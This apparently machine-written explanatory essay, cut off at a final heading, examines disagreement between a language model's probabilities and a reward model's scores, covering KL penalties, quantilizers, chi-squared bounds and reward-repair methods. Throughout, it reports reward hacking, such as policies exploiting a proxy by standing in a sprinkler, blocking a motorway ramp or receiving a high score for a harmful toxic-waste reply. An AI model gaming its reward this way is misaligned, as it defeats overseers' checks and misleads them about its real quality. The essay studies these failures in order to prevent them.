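# When a language model's own probabilities disagree with an external reward

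## What the policy's probability and the scorer's reward each measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. When developers train the model further, they usually also use a scorer, which may be another neural network, a language model acting as judge or an automatic test. The scorer rates each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. The probability and the score often agree, but sometimes an answer the model would almost never produce scores very well, or its most typical answer scores poorly. These disagreements matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because the score is only a proxy for what the designers want, and a model trained on a faulty score learns those faults.

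*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses PRISM, a collection of people's preferences among the answers of 21 language models, as a running example. In one comparison, a person asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's reply. Suppose a third model was trained mostly on text from before February 2018, when Ramaphosa took over from Zuma. It gives "Jacob Zuma" a high probability and the Ramaphosa reply a very low one, while a scorer trained on comparisons like this one rates the Ramaphosa reply highly.

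The scorer is right in this case, as anyone can check. But the person may have chosen GPT-4's reply for the name, the caution or the fuller sentence, and the record of the choice doesn't show which. A scorer that had learned to reward the manner but not the correct name would also give a high score to an equally courteous reply naming Thabo Mbeki, who left office in 2008. The imagined model would give that reply a low probability too, so the two numbers would look the same even though the scorer would be wrong.

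### The probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. The policy $\pi$ is the model treated as a rule that gives each answer a probability. The base model is the policy before training on the score in question.

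Multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum is the answer's log-probability, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. An answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of about 37 per cent, has a log-probability of about −40, which corresponds to a probability of about four in a billion billion. Such a low probability is normal because there are very many ways to fill 40 tokens, and longer answers usually have even lower log-probabilities. Calling an answer improbable is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other answers to the same prompt.

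Pre-training adjusts the model to give text that people wrote as high a probability as possible. The model's probability is therefore a forecast of what text is likely to follow, and a good forecast can favour a bad answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should represent the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. They make the same point about computer code. The training text contains many common mistakes and perhaps little excellent programming, so an accurate forecast gives an excellent program a low probability.

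The base model in these discussions has usually been fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers, so its probabilities reflect both general text and what a careful demonstrator would write. This gives some reason to expect more probable answers to be better. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, review earlier work in which quality rises with probability until the text is about as predictable as average human writing, then falls. In 50,000 answers from a version of Llama 2 (a family of models from Meta) trained to be helpful, they also found a modest rank correlation of 0.38 between an answer's log-probability under the base model and its reward. "Quality" here is a reward model's score, and the reward model and base model both came from Llama 2, which may explain some of their agreement.

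### The score

A reward model is a neural network that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Asking people for an absolute mark works badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, so they asked for choices among candidate answers. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

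$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one answer has reward 3 and another has reward 1, the formula predicts that people pick the first about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss is about 0.13 nats for a pair that the network ranks correctly by a gap of 2, and about 2.13 nats for a pair that it ranks the wrong way round by the same gap.

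Only differences between rewards matter, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by giving the rewards of the base model's own answers a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so one unit of reward is one standard deviation among those answers. Other developers use different scales. The gap between two rewards reflects how consistently people would choose one answer over the other, rather than how much better that answer is, so a trivial advantage that everybody notices can produce as large a gap as a serious one.

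The choices are also noisy. When choosing among four answers, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, and with their hired labellers only 38 per cent of the time on one task and 46 per cent on another. Random picking would give 25 per cent. They also built the reward model from the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and this is still common practice. So the scorer often starts as a near-copy of the policy it will rate, and can inherit its gaps.

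A verifier is a scorer that checks an answer by rule instead of estimating its quality from preferences. For instance, it may run a program against a test suite or compare a result with an answer key, and it typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Liu, Shi and Sun note that training can still be difficult, because passes may be rare and the policy has to produce one by chance before training can reinforce it. They also note that verifiers usually capture a narrow notion of quality. A test suite can pass a program with a bug that no test covers, or fail a correct program that prints its result in an unexpected format.

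### How training combines the two

Training on reward alone would discard the base model's probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, and that this happens even when the reward is perfect. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

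$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The KL divergence is the average, over the same answers, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their writing tasks, people rated only the style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

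The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out briefly, is a substitution. Solve the formula for $\log \pi_{\text{base}}$, put the result into the objective, and the reward cancels:

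$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

An example with two answers shows what the formula does. Answer A has a base log-probability of −40 and a reward of 1. Answer B has −60 and a reward of 3. B starts 20 nats behind, which makes it about 485 million times less probable than A. Each unit of reward adds $1/\beta$ nats, so B's two extra units add $2/\beta$. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a work on image generators, state the general rule for the ratio of any two answers, and it gives these results:

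| β | Nats that B gains from its extra reward | B's lead after the 20-nat deficit | Outcome at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | +20 | B is about 485 million times as probable as A |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | A and B are equally probable |
| 0.2 | 10 | −10 | A is about 22,000 times as probable as B |

So β sets how much improbability a unit of reward can buy. Neither the answers nor their rewards changed between the rows.

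Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. This reading is illuminating, but it makes β look more principled than it is. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the weight of the evidence depends on how reliable it is. Here developers choose the weight, and Ziegler and colleagues sometimes varied β during a run simply to hold the KL divergence near a target. The same β also applies to every answer, including kinds of answer that the scorer's training data hardly covered. Because they object to this uniform treatment, He and colleagues apply the penalty only to the roughly 10 per cent of samples whose score differs most from the scores of two other reward models.

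Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}})$. On this view, a reward measures how far an answer's probability should move from its starting value, but not what that value was. Tan and colleagues derived from this that, in large samples from an optimal policy, the average base log-probability must fall as the average reward rises. In their experiment, the correlation between the two averages was −0.93 across large batches of answers, although the correlation for single answers was positive.

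Real training only approximates the optimum, and the approximation is worst for improbable answers because the algorithm learns from answers that the policy produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that if a scorer errs only on a set of answers with low total probability under the initial policy, the errors barely affect training. By the same reasoning, a correct high score on such answers teaches little. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites matching evidence that training with verifiers improves a model's first attempt but rarely enables it to solve problems that the base model could not solve in many attempts. The proof depends on the total probability of the set. No developer will ever sample answer A, at −40 nats, or answer B, at −60, word for word, but B may belong to a large family of similar answers that appear every day.

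Best-of-n sampling uses the scorer without further training. The model draws $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ reaches rarer answers, much as a smaller β does, but it also raises the chance that the system picks an answer because the scorer overrated it.

### Two directions of conflict and four verdicts

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict as a strong disagreement in which an answer has a low base probability and a high reward, or the reverse. During training, a low reward on a probable answer takes effect at once because the policy produces such answers all the time. A high reward on an improbable answer has no effect until the policy samples something close to it.

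Their examples come from an experiment on harmful requests. One answer that they class as high in probability has a log-probability of −261.5 and a reward of −1.95. "High" is relative here, and their conflict scores compare each answer with others to the same prompt. Two of their improbable answers received high rewards. The first, a reply to a question about violent behaviour, has a log-probability of −462.0 and a reward of 3.48. They judge the reply benign and its high reward correct. The second, a reply to a question about toxic waste, has a log-probability of −412.3 and a reward of 3.91. This reply is harmful, but the reward model scored it highly because its training data had not included that category of harm.

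The question about the South African president illustrates four possible verdicts when the model's probability and the scorer's rating conflict. The scorer is wrong if it rates the courteous reply naming Mbeki highly because courteous replies won the comparisons in its training data. The model is wrong if it gives Ramaphosa a low probability because its training text ends before 2018. That probability may accurately predict the text, but it is a poor guide to the correct answer. Neither is wrong if the scorer rates GPT-4's two-sentence reply highly for being correct and helpful, while an up-to-date model gives it far less probability than the bare name because few people would use those exact words. Both are unreliable if the office changed hands last week, so that the probability reflects old text and the score reflects tone.

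How a real case is classified can depend on whether one looks at the outcome or the reason for it. Judged by outcome, the toxic-waste example looks like an error by the scorer, since the low probability was appropriate and the high reward was not. Liu and colleagues count it as shared ignorance because the base model had not seen that category of harm either, and its low probability may have been unrelated to the harm.

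## The view that disagreement mainly reveals errors in the scorer

One reason to suspect the scorer is its training data. Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons between answers that language models gave, so the data contain many probable answers and few improbable ones. For example, recent models seldom answer a question about the South African president with a courteous reply naming Thabo Mbeki, so hardly any comparisons include one. The reward model therefore gets little training in scoring such a reply as bad, and it extrapolates the score from replies with a similar tone.

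A scorer's extrapolations can be too low as often as too high, and in a random sample of answers the errors would roughly cancel. But training and best-of-n sampling favour the highest scores, and therefore overrated answers. Suppose a model gives 100 equally good answers to a prompt. Ninety are of a familiar kind, and the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.3. Ten are unusual, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most overrated familiar answer scores about 0.7 too high on average, and the most overrated unusual answer about 1.5 too high. One of the unusual answers gets the top score about nine times in ten.

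### Value estimates for actions missing from the data

Reinforcement learning researchers studied this problem in robots and games before it became a concern for language models. In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Many algorithms learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They repeatedly move this estimate towards a target:

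$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward in the record, $s'$ is the next state in the record, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $\pi(s')$ is the action that the current policy would take in $s'$. If the record contains no example of that action in that state, no data support the estimate, and the update copies the estimate's error into the estimate for the earlier step. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error.

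They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each of three experiments, one agent gathered data and a second agent learned only from those data:

- In the first, the gathering agent took a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, so the record covered a wide range of behaviour.
- In the second, both agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm, from the same growing record.
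- In the third, the record held a million steps from an agent that was already an expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first every time. The gap is most striking in the simultaneous experiment, where it appeared in every trial even though both agents had identical data. When learning from the expert's record, the second agent soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same pattern on several Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the data.

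Fujimoto and colleagues explain that the errors persist because an agent learning from a fixed record can't try an overrated action, get a poor result and correct its estimate, as an agent that can act would. Similarly, a policy trained against a frozen reward model can keep producing an overrated answer for the whole run, because no new human judgement lowers the score. To address the problem, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generative model on the record, had it propose actions like those in the data, and chose the proposal with the highest estimated value. Best-of-n sampling has much the same structure, with the base model making the proposals.

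The parallel is imperfect. A value estimate feeds into other value estimates, so errors can build up from step to step, whereas a reward model normally rates a finished answer once. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also consider the resemblance between offline learning and their own problem superficial, because offline learning suffers from missing data while their problem is a reward that measures the wrong thing. The scorer can therefore be wrong on improbable answers for either reason, and more data of the same kind would help only with the first.

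Staying near familiar behaviour guards against both, which is one reason Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty in 2019. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarisation project with proposing the penalty as a defence against reward hacking. They also cite that project for the observation that enough optimisation against a learned reward makes a language model produce nonsense.

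### Quantilizers

A KL penalty discourages answers that are improbable under the base model, but a high enough score can outweigh it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter rule, the quantilizer, which limits how far an answer's probability can rise above its base probability, however high its score. A quantilizer ranks the base model's answers by score, keeps the highest-scoring answers that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base model's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. One can approximate it with $q = 0.01$ by drawing 10,000 answers from the base model, keeping the 100 with the highest scores, and picking one at random.

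Discarding the other answers multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by $1/q$. So for every answer,

$$\pi_q(y \mid x) \le \frac{1}{q}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Now let $c(y)$ be the harm that an answer does, with $c(y) \ge 0$. Multiplying both sides by $c(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[c]$$

Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and $q$ is 0.01. The quantilizer then gives a harmful answer at most once in 10,000 times, and it reaches that rate only if every harmful answer scores in the top 1 per cent. If the scores are unrelated to harm, the rate stays at one in a million. The derivation doesn't depend on the scorer, so the limit holds however bad the scorer is, even for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

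Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be selected only if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its base probability. So best-of-100 also multiplies the rate of harm by at most 100.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker. A policy could give the one-in-a-million harmful answer 10 per cent of the time and otherwise behave like the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model would be only about 1.06 nats, compared with 4.6 nats (the logarithm of 100) for the quantilizer, yet it would give the harmful answer 100,000 times as often as the base model. If β is 0.1 and all other answers score equally, this policy is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective when the scorer overrates the harmful answer by only about 1.2 units.

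The guarantee depends on how often the base model does harm. If one in a hundred of its answers is harmful, a limit of 100 times that rate rules out nothing. If the rate is one in a million, a million answers from the quantilizer could still include about 100 harmful ones. The quantilizer also loses most of the benefit of an accurate scorer. Answer B in the earlier example was 20 nats less probable than answer A, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can raise B's probability by at most 4.6 nats, even if B's high score is accurate.

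### A proxy that is good on ordinary behaviour

The quantilizer's guarantee does not depend on how good the scorer is. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a guarantee that improves with the scorer's quality, so they needed to define a reasonable proxy. Earlier definitions were too strict. Under one, by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, a proxy turned out to be safe to optimise only if it was the true reward up to a change of scale. But a definition that accepted every proxy would be useless. Optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, for example, gives a terrible result, but nobody would say that a good proxy had been hacked.

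They judge the proxy by $\rho$, its correlation with the true reward across the base policy's own answers. A proxy qualifies if $\rho$ is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends with a lower true reward than the base policy had. By this definition, training that raises the true reward less than hoped is not hacking.

Most reward models would qualify. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.75. Hand-written rewards often qualify too, because designers write them with ordinary behaviour in mind. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward depends on commuting time. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes.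 A self-driving car can raise the average speed by stopping for good on a motorway ramp, which keeps the cars behind it from joining and slowing the traffic, but those cars never finish their commutes. Human drivers almost never do this, so it hardly affects the correlation.

The size of the danger follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. First standardise both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the base policy's answers. Call the standardised true reward $z$ and the standardised proxy $\tilde z$. Then

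$$\tilde z(y) = \rho\, z(y) + e(y)$$

The remainder $e$ is the part of the score that the true reward does not account for. On the base policy's answers it has a mean of 0, no correlation with $z$, and a variance of $1-\rho^2$. Averaging over the answers of a new policy $\pi$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\Big)$$

Developers can measure the average proxy score. They cannot see how much of it is error, but they can limit it. Since $e$ averages to zero under the base policy,

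$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)\, e(y) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}} \cdot \sqrt{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\; e(y)$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares. The squares of the second factor add up to the variance of $e$, which is $1-\rho^2$. The squares of the first factor add up to

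$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

which is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. Putting the pieces together gives the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})}\Big)$$

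The mathematical case against the scorer depends mainly on the division by $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A correlation weights each answer by how often the base policy gives it, so it barely restricts errors on rare answers. An answer that the base policy gives once in a million times could be overrated by as much as 600 standard deviations while the correlation remained at $\rho = 0.8$. The chi-squared divergence grows steeply when a policy moves towards such answers. It is about 10,000 for the policy that gave the one-in-a-million answer 10 per cent of the time, and 99 for the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

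However, the bound describes a very pessimistic worst case. The table applies it to quantilizers, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and scores that follow a bell curve on the base model's answers. All gains are in standard deviations. The last column gives the gain in true reward if the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the true reward.

| Fraction kept | Gain in proxy score | Most that error could contribute | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Gain with ordinary noise |
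|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.80 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.97 | −4.1 | 2.13 |

Keeping the highest-scoring half of the answers is certain to raise the true reward. That guarantee no longer holds when only the top tenth is kept, although with ordinary noise the true reward would still be rising. This proves that a scorer with a good record on typical answers could be badly wrong about unusual ones. Whether it usually is depends on how its errors are distributed, especially whether they have heavy tails.

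### The experiments

The bound suggests penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. For tasks with many steps, it also suggests comparing how often two policies reach each situation, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the occupancy measure, as well as which actions they choose there. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single answer, comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing answer probabilities.

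They tested the penalties in four settings. In the traffic simulator, the base policy imitated a standard model of human driving. In a simulated pandemic, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political consequences. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The fourth setting was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward.

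The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best chi-squared occupancy penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
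| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising any of them without a penalty made the true reward much worse. The policies that hacked the reward usually did so through behaviour with a high proxy reward, a low true reward and a very low probability under the base policy, which is the kind of conflict the view predicts. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but brought little or no improvement in the pandemic and glucose settings. Chi-squared was not the best penalty in every setting, since the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on occupancy.

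The results are good evidence that this failure happens, but not of how often. The first three settings came from an existing collection of reward-hacking examples, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, so a random sample of conflicts might look quite different.

In the language-model experiment, the "true" reward was itself a reward model, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could hack it as well. The improvement was modest. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the median win rate was 52.8 per cent with chi-squared and 51.5 per cent with KL. The difference in reliability was clearer. One of the five KL runs hacked the reward and won only 11.9 per cent of its comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0 per cent. Chi-squared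 also beat the base model at five of the nine penalty strengths tried, and KL at two. Working at more strengths matters because in practice developers have no true reward to help them pick the best one.

### When the base policy is poor

The main objection is that the base policy may not be worth staying close to. If it is bad at the task, good behaviour is improbable under it, and a penalty on improbable behaviour blocks the improvement the developers wanted. For example, in the pandemic setting, training on the true reward raised that reward from −12.26 to −2.65, and the best penalised policy achieved only about a fifth of that gain. In the traffic and glucose settings, the best penalised policies achieved about 85 per cent of the corresponding gains.

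Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot show any improvement if the only way to improve is through something the base policy never does. They also prove that for any correlation there are cases where a policy within the base policy's range improves both rewards and the bound still cannot rise above zero. The bound protects against ending up worse than the base policy, but this is of little use when the base policy is bad.

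Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, press the objection further. With a poor reference policy, a strong penalty keeps the trained policy poor and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy, so they expect that no strength will give near-optimal results. Their reply is to correct the scorer. They keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction $g$ to it:

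$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction depends on the state, the action and the next state. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and record what each does.
3. Ask for preferences between the two sets of records.
4. Refit $g$ to all the preferences collected so far, and start again.

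The reward can be changed to match a preference by raising the score of the preferred record or lowering the score of the other. The method favors lowering the other score. Where the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly, the method is designed to leave both scores alone. Both rules weaken as evidence accumulates. They reflect a belief that proxies mostly err by overrating things, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue is true of most known examples of reward hacking.

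They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The reference policies were often weak. Those for traffic and glucose imitated only a handful of demonstrations, and the one for the grid world had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. In all four settings, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative by the end. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and optimising the original proxy under the penalties from *Correlated Proxies*. They made the second alternative harder to beat by using the true reward to choose its best penalty. After two rounds of repair, their method was already well ahead of every alternative except in the traffic setting, where learning from scratch did equally well.

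The grid world shows why the reference policy helps even when it is poor. A sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the proxy rewards the robot for standing in it. One of the alternative methods also learned a correction, but it only compared the trained policy's records with one another. In all of these records, the robot headed for the sprinkler. In the preferred ones, it happened to pass more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward along that path and the robot kept taking it. Records from a policy that waters a few tomatoes elsewhere would have let the method compare heading for the sprinkler with watering tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method remained competitive even with a randomly initialised reference policy.

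I think this is a good reply to the objection, but it changes the practical advice. The earlier methods treat distance from the base policy as a reason to hold back. This approach asks a person to compare high-scoring behaviour with the reference policy's when the two differ, and the behaviour keeps its high score if the person prefers it.

The reply has only been tested under favourable conditions, though. A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, with some random noise, so the preferences reflected the standard that the scorer was missing. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and grid-world settings, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that collecting these from human experts would be too expensive. They ran each method three times, and none of the experiments involved a language model. In the glucose setting,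 training a policy on the repaired scorer for longer than the repair process had allowed eventually made the policy worse again.

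## The view that disagreement mainly reveals errors in the model

Training on a score is worthwhile only if the score contains something that the model's probabilities lack. Suppose a scorer agreed with the base model completely, so that every reward was a fixed multiple of the log-probability, $r(x,y) = a \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

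$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}$$

The answers stay in the same order, but the more probable ones gain probability and the rest lose it. If $a$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to about 0.69 and 0.31. Developers can get a similar effect without a scorer by lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates the output on the most likely tokens. Anything more that the model can learn from the reward has to come from answers that the scorer and the model rank differently. If developers attributed every such difference to an error in the scorer, they would have little reason to use one.

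The objection that the scorer extrapolates badly to unusual answers also applies to the base model, which has seen few of them and learned in pre-training only which text is likely. Some scorers don't extrapolate. A proof checker, for example, checks each line in the same way whether the proof is typical or unusual. Choosing the highest-scoring answers favours overrated ones only if the scorer overrates some answers.

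### Move 37

The best-known case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake.

AlphaGo chose its moves with three components. A policy network gave every legal move a probability, having learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Google's *AlphaGo*, the company's announcement of the system, puts its training data at 30 million moves. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search then looked ahead, repeatedly choosing which move $a$ to explore from position $s$ by finding the largest value of

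$$Q(s,a) + c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move. $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $N(s)$ counts all tries from that position, and $c$ is a constant. $Q(s,a)$ is the move's average result, which combines the value network's estimates with the outcomes of fast simulated games. An untried move with a probability of 0.2 gets 2,000 times the bonus of one with a probability of 0.0001. But the improbable move's bonus also grows as the search goes on, so the search can eventually try it. If the results are good, $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to that move.

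Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of move 37 being used at 1 in 10,000, which Envisioning's *Move 37* describes as the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human would play it. The disagreement was therefore within one system, between this network, which had learned from human games, and the search, which rated the move the best available. The network may even have been right about what humans would do, but its estimate did not measure how strong the move was.

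AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. This is evidence that the search chose a good move, although we can't know from one game what would have happened after a more ordinary one. Still, most of the moves that the policy network gave tiny probabilities were bad, which is why the network was useful for narrowing the search.

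Lee won the fourth game with the help of his own move 78, which Google DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000. The formula suggests how such a move could cause AlphaGo trouble. The search tries an improbable reply only a few times, which may not be enough to reveal in time that the reply is strong.

### Translations that were too probable

Machine translation provides evidence about the opposite conflict, in which the model gives a bad answer a high probability. Translation systems usually look for a probable output with beam search, which builds several partial translations at once and keeps only the most probable few after each token. The number kept is the beam size. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, and researchers could not tell how often it did.

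In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne used a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. Adding a token can never raise a translation's total log-probability, so the search can drop a partial translation as soon as its log-probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. Using this search, they showed that beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. Missing it often led to a better output, because the most probable translation was frequently empty.

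A model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a good one. Suppose it gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 70 per cent. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation needs only the token that marks the end of the text, so it is more probable if the model gives that token a probability of 0.001 at the start. The model also has to divide probability among many paraphrases of a good translation, while there is only one empty translation.

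A more thorough search can make the output worse. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) plots the results of an English-German system at different beam sizes. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, peaked at a beam size of 10. With larger beams, the translations became too short.

Freitag and colleagues used a learned scorer instead in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021). Their method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws $n$ translations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the model and picks the one that agrees best with the whole set:

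$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, y_j)$$

The function $u$ scores one translation as if the other were a correct reference. Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings, for $u$. Human evaluators preferred the resulting translations to those from beam search, which the translation model had given much higher probabilities.

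This is good evidence against treating a translation's probability as its quality, but the result isn't due to the scorer alone. The model generates every candidate, and its other samples serve as the references. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) explains that the chosen translation tends to belong to a probable cluster of similar ones, which excludes oddities such as the empty sentence. So the method doesn't rank translations by their individual probabilities, but it still relies on the model's distribution as a whole. The human evaluation matters as well, since a metric is likely to overrate a translation it was used to select. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) is a later attempt to reduce this bias.

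### Correct answers that are improbable as text

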